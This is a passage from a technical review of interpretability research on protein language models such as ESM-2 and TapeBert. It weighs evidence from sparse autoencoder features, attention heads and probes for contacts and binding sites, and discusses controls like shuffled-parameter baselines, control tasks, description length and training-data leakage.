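| Neurons | 320 | 46 | 15 |
| Autoencoder features | 10,240 | 2,548 | 143 |
| Autoencoder features, shuffled ESM-2 parameters | 10,240 | 0 | 0 |

Simon and Zou take the gap between 46 matches for neurons and 2,548 for autoencoder features as strong evidence of superposition. But they tested 32 times as many features as neurons, and the match rates are much closer, at 14 percent for neurons and 25 percent for features. The 25 percent may also be too high. The paper reports elsewhere that fewer than 20 percent of features are labelled, and its methods section describes counting feature–concept pairs, so a feature that matches several concepts may be counted more than once.

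The comparison with shuffled parameters is more convincing. The researchers shuffled the values within each weight matrix and bias of ESM-2, then trained new autoencoders with just as many features and repeated the matching. None of the new features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, so the dictionary size and the generous F1 can't have produced the original matches by themselves. Hundreds of the new features did match individual amino acids, because a random network still preserves amino-acid identity. A feature that responds to proline is therefore almost no evidence of what ESM-2 learned in training.

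A fixed F1 cutoff can be too easy to pass for common concepts. If a share π of residues has the property, a feature that is always active gets an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), which is 0.5 when π is one third. Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, instead required each feature to beat this trivial score by 0.2. They also used linear probes to identify which of an antibody's six binding loops, if any, contains a residue. Accuracy was 0.99 with the autoencoder's features and 0.98 with the original neurons, so the autoencoder had mostly reorganised information that a linear probe could already extract.

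### How many concepts has a model learned?

The number of features doesn't show what the hidden states contain, because researchers choose that number. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* describes about 16,000 interpretable features in ESMC. They come from an autoencoder with a dictionary of 16,384 features, 64 of which are active at each residue. Biohub also released versions with 8,192 to 131,072 features. It explains that a small dictionary might use one feature for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one might have separate features for zinc fingers, iron–sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops.

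How features are labelled matters just as much. Biohub used AI agents to write a description of each feature and test it on held-out proteins. Simon and Zou earlier used Claude to describe 1,200 features and predict how strongly each would activate on new proteins. The median correlation between the predicted and true values was 0.72. But Claude received database information about the new proteins and predicted only the highest activation in each one. A description could therefore score well by naming the right protein family without identifying the right residues.

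*RumiFold* used a stricter rule, labelling a feature only if it predicted a concept on held-out proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size. 13.7 percent of features passed, compared with 1.1 percent for the untrained dictionary. Its model had learned from structures, so the result isn't evidence that structure emerges from sequences alone, but the same rule would work on ESMC.

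Many of the features that researchers can label concern protein families. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai et al., 2025) found that many ESM-2 features activate only on particular families. *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (Gujral, Bafna et al., 2025) compared features with Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what proteins do. According to MIT News, those features most often tracked protein family and certain functions, such as metabolic processes. Members of a family usually share a fold, so a feature that detects the family can help predict structure without representing any geometry.

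### Testing features against geometry

To look for structure more directly, Simon and Zou found the residue where each feature was most active, then compared the feature's activity on residues within two positions along the chain with its activity on residues within 6 angstroms in space. Some features were active mainly on neighbours in the chain, others on neighbours in space. The two groups overlap because residues next to each other in the chain are also close in space, so only clearly higher activity on the spatial neighbours suggests that a feature reflects the fold.

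Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, tested the same small ESM-2 with newly trained autoencoders. Around each residue they took a window of 21 residues from an AlphaFold structure and summarised it in 44 numbers, including the curvature and twist of the backbone and how many contacts it makes. For each feature, they trained a classifier to predict from these numbers where the feature would be active. They then shuffled the active positions within each protein 100 times to see what scores chance would produce. The table gives the percentage of features that each kind of information predicted significantly better than chance:

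| Information used | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local geometry | 84 | 93 | 94 |
| Sequence motifs | 69 | 78 | 77 |
| Position in the chain | 62 | 79 | 71 |
| Database labels for residues | 42 | 61 | 68 |

Geometric annotations pass the significance test for the most features, but the test is easy to pass. A residue's position in the chain provides very little information about the fold, yet it passes the test for 79 percent of features in layer 4. A typical feature is active on about 1 percent of a protein's residues, so even a weak pattern can be significant. Setlur and colleagues point out that significance here doesn't measure how well an annotation predicts the feature.

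The 44 numbers also include the rough amino-acid composition of the window, so some of the "geometric" matches may not depend on geometry. Even without the composition numbers, a feature for proline would probably pass the test, because proline restricts how the backbone can bend. Simon and Zou's network with shuffled parameters also has such features. A stronger test would compare the classifier's accuracy on features from trained and shuffled versions of ESM-2, and count only the improvement from adding geometry to amino-acid composition.

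Comparisons between trained models avoid part of this problem, since amino-acid detectors should appear in all of them. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that features from the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 predicted contact maps and matched biological concepts significantly better than those from smaller models. *Structural Locality Differentiates Residue-Tokenised Bidirectional and Causal Protein Language Model Families* compared ESM-2 with RITA, which reads proteins from left to right. At all nine depths tested, ESM-2's features were more concentrated than RITA's on residues close together in space, and the result held on new proteins and with retrained autoencoders. ProGen2, another left-to-right model, had similarly weak contact signals in its attention. Since RITA's weakness appears in its hidden states, the way researchers read attention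 maps can't fully explain why left-to-right models show weaker structural signals.

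## Do these models mark binding sites, or only amino acids that are common there?

Vig and colleagues found attention heads that put about half of their large attention weights on binding sites, although binding sites make up less than 5 percent of residues. This doesn't show that the heads recognise binding. At least one of them attends mostly to cysteine, an amino acid that often binds metals. Binding sites also change little over evolution, so a model could find them by learning only which positions are conserved. Later studies have found similar associations, but most compared binding sites with random residues, which doesn't rule out either explanation.

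### Binding without the partner

Both residues of a contact are in the sequence, so they can coevolve and a model can learn the correlation between them. A binding partner is usually missing from the sequence. The sequence of a zinc-binding protein, for example, has no letter for zinc, so masked language modelling never trains the model to predict it. The model can only learn the effects of binding on the protein's own sequence.

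Binding sites tend to be conserved, because a mutation that stops an essential protein from binding tends to disappear from the population. They can also share local motifs, short patterns of amino acids that recur wherever proteins do the same job. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that catalytic centres, binding interfaces and modification sites all have such conserved patterns. A model that learns these patterns will often identify binding sites correctly, but it may have no separate representation of binding.

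### Attention to binding sites

Vig and colleagues analysed 5,000 proteins, taking their binding-site labels from the Protein Data Bank, an archive of measured structures. They used the same alignment score as for contacts, except that only the residue receiving attention counts. A head's score is the share of its attention weights above 0.3 that go to binding-site residues. The background rate is 4.8 percent.

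| Model | Best head | Multiple of background | Average head |
|---|---|---|---|
| TapeBert | 48.2% | 10.0 | 13.2% |
| ProtAlbert | over 50% | over 10.4 | 19.8% |
| ProtBert | 50.7% | 10.6 | 16.0% |
| ProtBert-BFD | 45.6% | 9.5 | 15.1% |
| ProtXLNet | 15.1% | 3.1 | 6.2% |

In ProtAlbert, 22 of the 768 heads score above 50 percent. ProtXLNet is the exception, and the researchers can't tell whether this is because of its architecture or its different training task.

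The top ten heads in each model exceed the background rate by far more than chance would explain. But as with contacts, shuffling each row of weights is a weak control, because a head that always attends to cysteine would also fall to roughly the background rate after shuffling.

The score also counts each large attention weight separately, even when many positions attend to the same residue. This is less of a problem for contacts. Suppose a head puts 150 large weights on one binding-site residue in a single protein, and one large weight on a non-binding residue in each of 150 other proteins. It scores 50 percent but puts large weights on a binding site in only one of the 151 proteins. Counting each attended residue once would fix this.

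The researchers' example is HIV-1 protease, where most of the strong attention from TapeBert's head 7-1 goes to glycine 27, part of the binding site for inhibitor drugs. The virus's proteins didn't evolve to bind those drugs, so the model can't have learned about the drugs from sequences. But glycine 27 also belongs to a motif of aspartate, threonine and glycine that retroviral proteases share because they need it to cut other proteins, and attention to this conserved motif would produce the same pattern.

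### A probe for binding sites

Vig and colleagues also fitted a linear probe to the hidden states after each TapeBert layer, training on 5,734 proteins and testing on 1,418. They scored it by P@L/20 because about one residue in twenty is in a binding site. In a protein of 200 residues, the probe picks the ten residues it rates most likely to be in a binding site. Ten random picks would include about 0.5 binding-site residues on average.

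The paper reports the results only in a chart, on a scale from about 0.10 to 0.16. Even in the best layer, fewer than two of the ten picks were right on average, which is better than chance but far below the 48 percent for TapeBert's best head. The gap probably comes from the scoring. The probe has to pick residues in every protein, while a head is scored only where it has large weights, and it can have none in proteins without an obvious target.

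The paper doesn't compare the probe with a baseline fitted to amino acids alone. Hidden states encode which amino acid is at each position, so a linear probe can learn that cysteines and histidines are more likely to bind something than alanines. Some of the probe's advantage over chance must come from this, but the paper doesn't report how much.

### The head that attends to cysteine

TapeBert's head 11-6 is one of the paper's strongest examples. It puts 49 percent of its large weights on binding sites. It also puts 64 percent on post-translational modifications, residues that the cell alters chemically after building the chain, for example by attaching a phosphate group. Only 0.8 percent of residues in the data are modified. (The paper also gives 48.2 percent as the highest binding-site score of any TapeBert head, so one of the two figures is slightly off.)

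This is also the head that puts 83.2 percent of its large weights on cysteine, although cysteine makes up only 1.3 percent of residues. Vig and colleagues don't connect these figures, but a head that attended only to cysteine could score well on both properties. Cysteines bind zinc, iron and other partners, and they form disulfide bonds with each other, which many databases count as modifications.

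If all three percentages described the same weights, at least 32 percent of the weight would fall on cysteines in binding sites, because the 83.2 percent on cysteines and the 49 percent on binding sites add up to 132.2 percent. That overlap is about two thirds of the head's weight on binding sites. By the same reasoning, at least 47 percent would fall on modified cysteines, or about three quarters of the head's weight on modifications. These estimates are rough because the researchers measured amino-acid preferences on one dataset and binding and modification on another.

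We can also ask what score a pure preference for cysteine would produce. Let $s(a)$ be the share of a head's large weights on amino acid a, and $r(a)$ the share of residues of that kind that are in binding sites. If the head chooses at random among residues of the same kind, its expected score is

$$\sum_a s(a)\,r(a)$$

For head 11-6 to reach 49 percent this way, about 58 percent of cysteines would have to be in binding sites. If only 20 percent were, the expected score would be about 17 percent. The paper doesn't give the actual percentage, but anyone with the labelled dataset could calculate it.

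For modifications, the published figures imply that at most 62 percent (0.8/1.3) of cysteines are modified, even if every modified residue is a cysteine. A head that did not distinguish modified cysteines from others should score at most 51 percent, but head 11-6 scores 64 percent. It may therefore favour modified cysteines. Alternatively, most of its large weights may fall in proteins where nearly every cysteine is bonded. The two datasets may also differ in how much cysteine they contain.

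The head is in layer 11 of 12, but it could still have a simple preference for one amino acid. Pomerants and colleagues found that the heads biased towards particular amino acids in ESM-3 are concentrated in the middle and later layers. Some of those heads attend to their preferred amino acids throughout the protein, and others only in certain regions. The latter use context as well as amino acid identity, so a head with a strong preference for cysteine may still attend to some cysteines more than others.

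The same effect could raise the average head's score. If each of the 20 amino acids had one head devoted to it, the average head would put 5 percent of its attention on cysteine, nearly four times cysteine's frequency. Histidine and tryptophan, which are also uncommon, would get a disproportionate share too. If rare amino acids are over-represented in binding sites, the average score would exceed the background even if no head detected binding sites.

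ProtXLNet suggests that something besides amino-acid preference contributes to the attention to binding sites in the other four models. In ProtXLNet, 18 of the 20 amino acids have a head that puts more than 25 percent of its large attention weights on them, the most of any of the five models, yet it has the weakest attention to binding sites. The comparison is loose, since a head can pass 25 percent without being as selective as head 11-6.

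### Baselines that would settle it

Three baselines would separate these explanations. The first predicts binding sites from the amino acid alone. The second uses only conservation, measured from an alignment of related proteins:

$$C_i = \ln 20 + \sum_a f_i(a)\,\ln f_i(a)$$

As before, $f_i(a)$ is the share of proteins with amino acid a in column i. A column that is always cysteine scores ln 20, or 3.0, and one that is half lysine and half glutamate scores 2.3. The third baseline combines the two, and a logistic regression can then test whether attention adds anything:

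$$p_i = \sigma\big(b + u(x_i) + v\,C_i + w\,A_i\big)$$

Here $u(x_i)$ is a fitted term for the amino acid at position i, and $A_i$ is the attention that position receives. The test is whether including $A_i$ improves predictions on proteins from held-out families. A hidden-state probe's score could replace $A_i$.

If the amino acid alone predicts binding sites as well as attention does, the apparent marking of binding sites only reflects which amino acids are common there. A match with conservation would be more interesting, because the baseline calculates conservation from a whole alignment, while the model receives one sequence. The model must then have learned from its training data which positions evolution preserves. But evolution also preserves residues that hold the fold together, so only an improvement over the combined amino acid and conservation baseline would point to something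 more specific to binding.

For example, a protein might have two fully conserved cysteines, one that binds a zinc ion and another in the core that binds nothing. Since the amino acid and conservation are the same, higher attention to the first across many such pairs would be good evidence that the model marks binding sites, not only amino acids that are common there.

Nobody seems to have run all three baselines on the same model. The October 2026 review *From conservation scores to language models* still repeats the figures of 51 percent for binding sites and 64 percent for modifications. It warns that attention may not explain a model's behaviour, which is a separate problem from amino-acid composition.

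### Do binding sites help a model recognise the family?

Vig and colleagues accept that conservation plays a part. They suggest that binding sites remain conserved while the rest of a sequence changes, and that certain binding motifs occur mostly in certain protein families. A binding site therefore gives the model a high-level description of the protein, which helps it predict masked residues elsewhere in the chain.

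This would explain why attending to a conserved residue is useful. A fully conserved cysteine has no mutual information with other columns in its family's alignment, but it can still help a model trained on thousands of families recognise which family a sequence belongs to. If so, attention should go to the same aligned positions across a family, and early enough for later layers to use the result. It should also go to conserved residues that bind nothing.

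Nayar, Tartici and Altman (2025) partly test this in *Paying attention to attention*. They ran the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 on 20,085 human proteins. For each layer, they averaged the attention maps of all heads and added up each column to get the total attention each residue receives. They sorted these totals and fitted two straight lines to the curve. In the layer with the sharpest bend between the lines, they called the residues before the bend "high-attention sites".

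Ninety percent of proteins had between one and nine high-attention sites. These sites emerged between layers 6 and 14 in 90 percent of proteins, most often at layer 10 of 33. For 94.7 percent of proteins, attention maps correlated best with ESM-2's predicted contact map in the last layer, well after the high-attention sites appeared.

Attention to the sites changed across layers in similar ways within families. A distance based on these changes separated families better than averages of ESM-2's final hidden states did. The silhouette score was 0.56 for the attention-based distance and −0.07 for the averages, on a scale from −1 to 1 where higher scores mean that proteins are closer to their own family than to others. This fits the idea that early attention helps to identify the family. The researchers don't claim that the sites are directly involved in the model's decisions.

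The sites are also often near active sites, the residues where an enzyme carries out its reaction:

| Distance to an active site | High-attention sites | Random sites |
|---|---|---|
| Within 8 angstroms | 40.9% | 3.83% |
| Within 4 angstroms | 17.9% | 0.85% |

Nayar and colleagues measured distances between C-alpha atoms. Neighbouring residues in the chain are about 3.8 angstroms apart, so a site within 4 angstroms is usually the active residue itself or the one next to it. When a protein had several sites of each kind, they used the closest pair, which raises the figures unless they did the same for the random sites.

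Random residues are an easy baseline to beat because enzymes use a few amino acids, such as histidine, serine and aspartate, for much of their chemistry, and their active sites are usually conserved. A list of each protein's most conserved histidines would also beat this baseline.

The researchers report that 56.5 percent of high-attention sites are at positions where at most half the proteins in the family's alignment share the most common amino acid. They conclude that the model isn't simply attending to conserved positions. That would also count against the simplest form of the family explanation, because a residue that varies within a family is a poor marker of that family.

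But their measure of conservation is coarse. The 20,085 proteins belong to 7,289 families, fewer than three per family on average. In a family of two, a position can have only 50 or 100 percent agreement, so one substitution puts it in the low group. Alignments with relatives from many species would give a better estimate. It would also help to know how conserved the other positions in these proteins are.

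Of the high-attention sites, 11.4 percent are fully conserved, and 92.7 percent of those overlap a known active site. These need to be compared with fully conserved residues that receive little attention. If most of those are active sites too, attention adds nothing beyond conservation.

### Sites that act at a distance

Drug developers are interested in allosteric sites, where binding changes what happens at a distant active site, and researchers have begun to look for these sites in attention. *Allo-Allo* picks out ESM-2 attention heads that capture links between allosteric residues, and reports an area under the precision–recall curve 67 percent higher than that of earlier methods. This is good evidence that attention is useful for prediction, but it doesn't show where the information comes from, because the earlier methods may have used conservation poorly.

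Peter Kim Lab's *AlloGator* ranks residues by how strongly they attend to the active site, which the user must supply. It is used to find residues with high attention to the active site but no direct contact with it, which matters because many heads follow contacts. *Uncovering the molecular basis of kinase activity and substrate recognition with phospho-PCA* uses ESM-1b and averages attention in the opposite direction, from the active site to the rest of the protein. It excludes only the active-site residues and their immediate neighbours in the chain, so residues that touch the active site in the folded protein can still qualify.

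The kinase study also uses a low cutoff, flagging residues that receive an average attention weight of at least 0.005. In a kinase domain of about 260 residues, perfectly even attention would give each residue 0.0038, so a residue needs only 1.3 times that to be flagged.

In *Topological attention asymmetry in ESM-2 attention implicitly encodes the allosteric hierarchy*, Moya-Garcia uses random sites and shuffled sequences as controls. In one protein, the adenosine A2A receptor, the study found that heads tuned to functional sites have more asymmetric attention than the background. Shuffling a sequence destroys its motifs, fold and resemblance to its protein family all at once, so the shuffled control can't distinguish the effects of binding from those of conservation.

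### Binding sites among autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders rewrite hidden states as a few active features, and many of these features have labels about binding. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses GPT-5's descriptions of all 16,384 features of an autoencoder on the largest ESMC. In these descriptions, 2,984 features are classified as ligand-binding sites (a ligand is a molecule that a protein binds), 1,189 as catalytic function and 698 as modifications, together 30 percent of all features.

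*RumiFold* counted annotated concepts instead of features. Only 17 of 141 binding-site concepts and 7 of 69 active-site concepts had a dedicated feature in an autoencoder trained on ESMC. Most of the labelled features detected a family or domain and were active on a few residues of each member. A written description of such a feature could easily mention binding, because binding is often the family's function.

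RumiFold's own model, which was trained on known structures to fold proteins, had features for 13 of the 69 active-site concepts, and 19 after further training on protein function. This suggests supervised training made functional sites more distinct than in ESMC.

Larger models trained only on sequences also have features that match more concepts. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* found features for 233 of 476 Swiss-Prot concepts in the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, compared with 72 to 95 in the smallest version. Coverage rose especially sharply for protein domains, from at most 28 percent to 76 percent, so the higher total is weak evidence about binding sites.

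Simon and Zou give closer examples. Three of their ESM-2 features are active on different parts of the binding site in kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups. Another is active next to the residues that bind a sugar-carrying molecule in a group of bacterial enzymes. They used this feature to suggest binding sites in related proteins where none were annotated, but they haven't confirmed them. These features do more than detect a protein family, since they distinguish positions within its proteins. They could still be detecting conserved motifs, and the control with shuffled ESM-2 parameters doesn't test for that, because shuffling removes what the model learned about conservation as well as anything it learned about binding sites.

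In *Structure tokens sharpen the feature vocabulary of protein language models*, Steenwyk compared features from the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 with those from ESM-3, which also learned from structures, and found that 78 percent of features converged between the two models, against 14.2 percent in a permuted baseline. Features common to both models predicted functional sites with an AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.661 for features found in only one. AUROC is the chance that a random functional residue ranks above a random non-functional one, so guessing would score 0.5.

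A predictor with a high AUROC can still produce many false positives when the target is rare. In Vig and colleagues' data, 4.8 percent of residues are in binding sites. A typical predictor with an AUROC of 0.925 could find 85 percent of them while wrongly flagging 15 percent of the other residues. Only about 22 percent of the flagged residues would then be in binding sites. Even randomised networks produce features for single amino acids, so these features should appear in both models. Some of the gap between 0.925 and 0.661 could therefore come from amino-acid identity.

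*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares features with laboratory measurements instead of database labels. It matches ESM-2 features to annotations such as "ATP binding site" and checks how they respond when one amino acid in the protein changes. Mutations that lowered a feature's activation below its normal level at more positions caused a greater loss of function in experiments. The researchers hadn't trained the features on those experiments, so the features track something that matters for the protein's function. But a mutation can destroy function by unfolding the protein or by blocking binding, and mutations at conserved positions tend to do more damage either way. Comparing mutations at equally conserved positions inside and outside the binding site would separate the effects of unfolding from those of blocked binding.

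## How can a probe mislead, and which controls catch it?

A probe can score well even if the language model has learned no structure. The signal may come from the probe's training, the network's architecture, or distance along the chain. Picking the best of hundreds of attention heads or testing on proteins whose relatives were in the training data can also inflate the score. Controls exist for all of these problems, but researchers have run only some of them on protein language models. The evidence from attention probes for contacts is fairly solid, while probes on hidden states have been tested much less.

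### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe trains on labelled examples, so it may learn the task from them instead of reading the answer from the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, a language model for English. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these random labels, so a probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

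| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes were about equally accurate on the real task. But the largest one learned random labels almost as well, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. For this task, training on fewer examples also raised selectivity, the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on random labels. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

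Selectivity and accuracy can also rank layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 percent against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe relies on it there. The same could be true of amino-acid identity in TapeBert, which might help explain why probes can read secondary structure from its lower layers. Vig and colleagues ran no control task on their hidden-state probes, so their layer-by-layer results can't rule this out.

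### Designing a control task for proteins

The English control would not work if copied directly to proteins, because there are only 20 amino acids and a linear probe could identify each one and learn its random label. Almost any probe would then score close to 100 percent on the control.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a problem with using random labels as a control. The control relies on the hidden states not containing those labels, but a hidden state that identifies a word also determines any label that depends only on the word. One of the paper's probing methods scored 74.5 percent on random labels, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

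A protein version could give a random label to each of the 8,000 possible three-residue sequences, too many for a small linear probe to memorise. For contacts, a better template is the control in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of text models. Its probes could have scored well just by recognising where in a chain of reasoning a hidden state came from. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, trained new probes on them, and subtracted the new probes' scores from those of the main probes. All 50 main probes scored higher than the probes trained on shuffled labels.

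The equivalent for proteins would be to shuffle contact labels among residue pairs with the same sequence separation. A probe trained on those labels could learn how the contact rate varies with separation, but not which pairs touch. Shuffling only among pairs that also have the same two amino acids would make the control stricter.

### Measuring the effort a probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. If the hidden states encode the labels simply, a probe can learn the labels from a few examples, and the remaining labels take fewer bits to send.

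Suppose that 1,000 residues each have a yes-or-no label. Without a probe, sending the labels takes 1,000 bits. Now send the first 100 uncompressed, train a probe on them, and use it to encode the other 900. If it gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, a label costs −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits, and the total is 237 bits. With a less convenient representation, the probe might manage only 0.6 until it has seen 500 labels, and 0.9 after that. The total is then 471 bits, although both probes end up equally good. In general,

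$$\text{bits} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{s=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_s\big(y_{t_s+1},\ldots,y_{t_{s+1}} \mid h\big)$$

where K is the number of classes and $p_s$ is the probe trained on the first $t_s$ labels.

On the same English task, Voita and Titov's probe reached 97.5 percent accuracy on real labels and 91.9 percent on random ones. Description length differed much more, at 96,000 bits for the real labels and 515,000 for the random ones. In ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the random labels still had a longer description length. Accuracy was misleading for that layer in eight of ten probe designs, while description length was misleading in none.

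Rao and colleagues' experiments on ESM-1b come close to this test because they varied the number of proteins used to train the probes. The hidden-state probe needed far more proteins than the attention probe to reach a similar precision, so its labels would almost certainly take more bits to send. This means that information about contacts is harder for a probe to extract from the hidden states, not that the hidden states contain less of it.

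### Why a small attention probe is safer

A probe can memorise labels only if it can identify what each label belongs to. Hidden states make this easy because they encode the amino acid and much of its surroundings. Rao and colleagues' attention probe receives only one number per head for each pair of residues, so it can't look up a label for an amino acid, a short motif or a particular protein. It is also about 2,000 times smaller than their hidden-state probe.

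That larger probe is bilinear. Hewitt and Liang tested bilinear probes on a task about pairs of words, and the probes reached 89.0 percent accuracy with the real pairings and 82.4 percent with pairings set by random rules. A probe can therefore have a simple formula without being selective.

Many attention heads favour particular amino acids, so attention weights carry some information about them, but average product correction removes much of it. Probes also perform well when trained on just one protein or on Gremlin's predictions, which makes it very unlikely that they learned to predict contacts on their own.

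### What an untrained network can do

A network with random parameters still mixes information between positions, so a probe trained on it can use the context of a word or residue even though the network has learned nothing.

Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's word vectors into an untrained network, and a linear probe on its output labeled 96.3 percent of parts of speech correctly, compared with 96.6 percent for a probe on ELMo's trained second layer. Voita and Titov also found a small gap in accuracy, with 97.8 percent for a trained layer and 95.7 percent for a random one. The gap was clearer in the number of bits needed to encode the labels given each layer's output, which was 192,000 for the trained layer and 294,000 for the random one.

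Secondary structure is the protein property most exposed to this problem, because a short stretch of sequence already gives good clues to it. An untrained transformer could pass some of those clues to each residue's hidden state. Vig and colleagues found no attention weights above their threshold in a model with random parameters, but that doesn't rule out this possibility, because a probe can also use weights below the threshold. If weights in an untrained model vary between 0.004 and 0.006, a probe can still use the difference by applying a large coefficient.

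The best control would be to fit the same probe to an untrained copy of the model. Indirect evidence suggests that an untrained transformer would not come near ESM-1b's score on contacts, since Rao and colleagues' probe did poorly even on TapeBert, which is trained. The hidden-state probes for secondary structure and binding sites have no comparable check. Simon and Zou used ESM-2 with shuffled parameters as this kind of control for autoencoder features, but not for linear probes.

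### Predictors that know only distance or amino acids

A predictor that uses only the distance between two residues along the chain must give the same score to every pair with the same separation. A chain of L residues has L − 24 pairs that are exactly 24 apart, which is more than L/2 in any chain longer than 48. If these are the pairs most likely to touch, they fill all of the top L/2 predictions, and the predictor's P@L/2 is the contact rate at that separation.

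For distance along the chain alone to explain Thorstenson's score of 0.459 on the 29 proteins without close relatives, almost half of all residue pairs 24 apart would have to touch. A chain of 200 residues would then have 81 contacts at that one separation, out of about 260 at all separations from 6 upwards. Real folds are not that regular, so distance along the chain explains very little of the long-range precision.

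The distance between residues along the sequence could explain part of Vig and colleagues' probe results. They included pairs as close as 6 positions apart, where contacts are more common than at longer separations, and scored only the top L/5 predictions, where L is the protein's length. Their paper doesn't compare the probes with a predictor that uses only separation, although building one would require only a table of contact rates at each separation.

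Thorstenson tested a related idea by discarding heads whose maps still correlated with 1/|i − j| after average product correction, then averaging the rest. This was never the best way to combine heads across 16 combinations of model and dataset. Heads that mostly track distance therefore don't seem to make the average worse, though the test doesn't measure how well distance alone would do.

A predictor that uses only the identities of the two amino acids also predicts long-range contacts poorly. At the frequencies in Vig and colleagues' data, a 200-residue protein has about 11 isoleucines and 14 valines, which repel water and often sit in the core. These form about 120 long-range isoleucine-valine pairs, enough to fill the top L/2 (100) predictions. If those pairs touched three times as often as average, precision would be about 4 percent. Cysteine pairs may touch far more often, but a typical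 protein of this length has only about three of them.

To test both influences at once, researchers could fit

$$p_{ij} = \sigma\big(u(|i-j|) + v(x_i, x_j) + w\,A_{ij}\big)$$

where $u$ depends on separation, $v$ on the two amino acids, and $A_{ij}$ is the attention score. The question is how much precision falls on new proteins without the last term. For contacts read from the best heads, the arithmetic above suggests a large drop. Binding sites are a different matter, because a preference for cysteine could account for much of the apparent signal.

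### Choosing heads on one set and testing on another

If researchers choose the best of hundreds of attention heads and score it on the same proteins, its score will be inflated. Scoring it on new proteins corrects this, because a head that did well by chance will drop to its true precision.

Vig and colleagues chose and scored their top attention heads on the same 5,000 proteins, which biases the scores upward. Their correction for the number of heads reduces the risk of calling a head significant by chance, but it doesn't remove this bias. The bias is probably tiny, because the scores are near 45 percent and there are so many proteins.

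Thorstenson selected heads on one set of proteins and measured their precision on another. The choice of proteins for selection hardly mattered, so the heads were not picked by luck. With 15 proteins, all 20 random draws gave the same ten heads as the full pool of 50. Even with three, precision on 50 other proteins stayed between 0.782 and 0.795.

### Leakage from the training data

A protein language model may have trained on the proteins that researchers later use to test it, or on close relatives. This overlap can help the model by giving it more examples of the test protein's family. When it does, the score doesn't measure how well the model does on unfamiliar proteins. The overlap can't reveal contacts directly, as leakage can reveal the answers in supervised learning, because the model trains only on sequences.

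The usual precaution is to avoid splitting similar proteins between the probe's training and test sets, but the test proteins may still overlap with the language model's own training data. In *Beware of Data Leakage from Protein LLM Pretraining*, Hermann, Fiedler and colleagues (2024) predicted proteins' melting points using this kind of split and one that also kept test proteins away from the language model's training data. The usual split distorted measured performance by an average of 11.1 percent.

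Szymborski and Emad (2026), in *A flaw in using pretrained protein language models*, found inflated scores in another task, predicting which proteins interact. They also trained small language models on data with the overlap removed. Neither study tested contact prediction, so their figures can't serve as estimates for it.

Thorstenson built a filtered test set for contacts, starting with 553 proteins from CAMEO, a continuing benchmark based on newly released structures. All 553 entered the structure database after ESM-2's training data was compiled. A newly released structure can have a sequence that was already known, so he also removed any protein that matched a UniRef50 sequence at 50 percent identity or more over at least 80 percent of its length. That left 56 proteins, 39 of which had at least 75 residues. He used 10 of those 39 to choose attention heads and the other 29 for testing.

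| Method and model | Standard benchmark, 200 proteins | Filtered set, 29 proteins | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten heads, ESM-2 (650 million) | 0.762 | 0.459 | 30 |
| Ten heads, ESM-2 (3 billion) | 0.790 | 0.463 | 33 |
| Ten heads, ProtT5-XL | 0.727 | 0.418 | 31 |
| Ten heads, ESM-1b | 0.661 | 0.348 | 31 |
| Categorical Jacobian, ESM-2 (650 million) | 0.733 | 0.369 | 36 |

The drops are similar across models, but this isn't independent confirmation because all the models were tested on the same 29 proteins. Still, 0.459 is far above chance for pairs this far apart, so memorising close relatives can't be the only reason attention maps contain contacts.

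### Why the gap isn't a measure of memorisation

Thorstenson treats the 30 to 36 points as an upper bound on the effect of overlap, because the two test sets differ in other ways, including size. If precision varied between proteins with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average over 29 proteins would have a standard error of nearly 5 points.

The filtered proteins may also be harder, and difficulty can lower precision by much more than 30 points even without a leakage filter. The same method scored 0.166 on the CASP14 free-modelling targets, which no date cutoff kept out of ESM-2's training data, since the contest took place in 2020 and the training sequences come from a 2021 release.

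The filter itself probably makes the test harder. It removes proteins with close relatives in the database, but a model needs those relatives to learn how a family's residues vary together. Thorstenson used the current version of UniRef50 instead of the one ESM-2 trained on, so the filter also removed proteins whose relatives were discovered later. The remaining proteins have unusually few known relatives, and even a model that had memorised nothing and had only learned coevolution from families would be expected to do worse on them.

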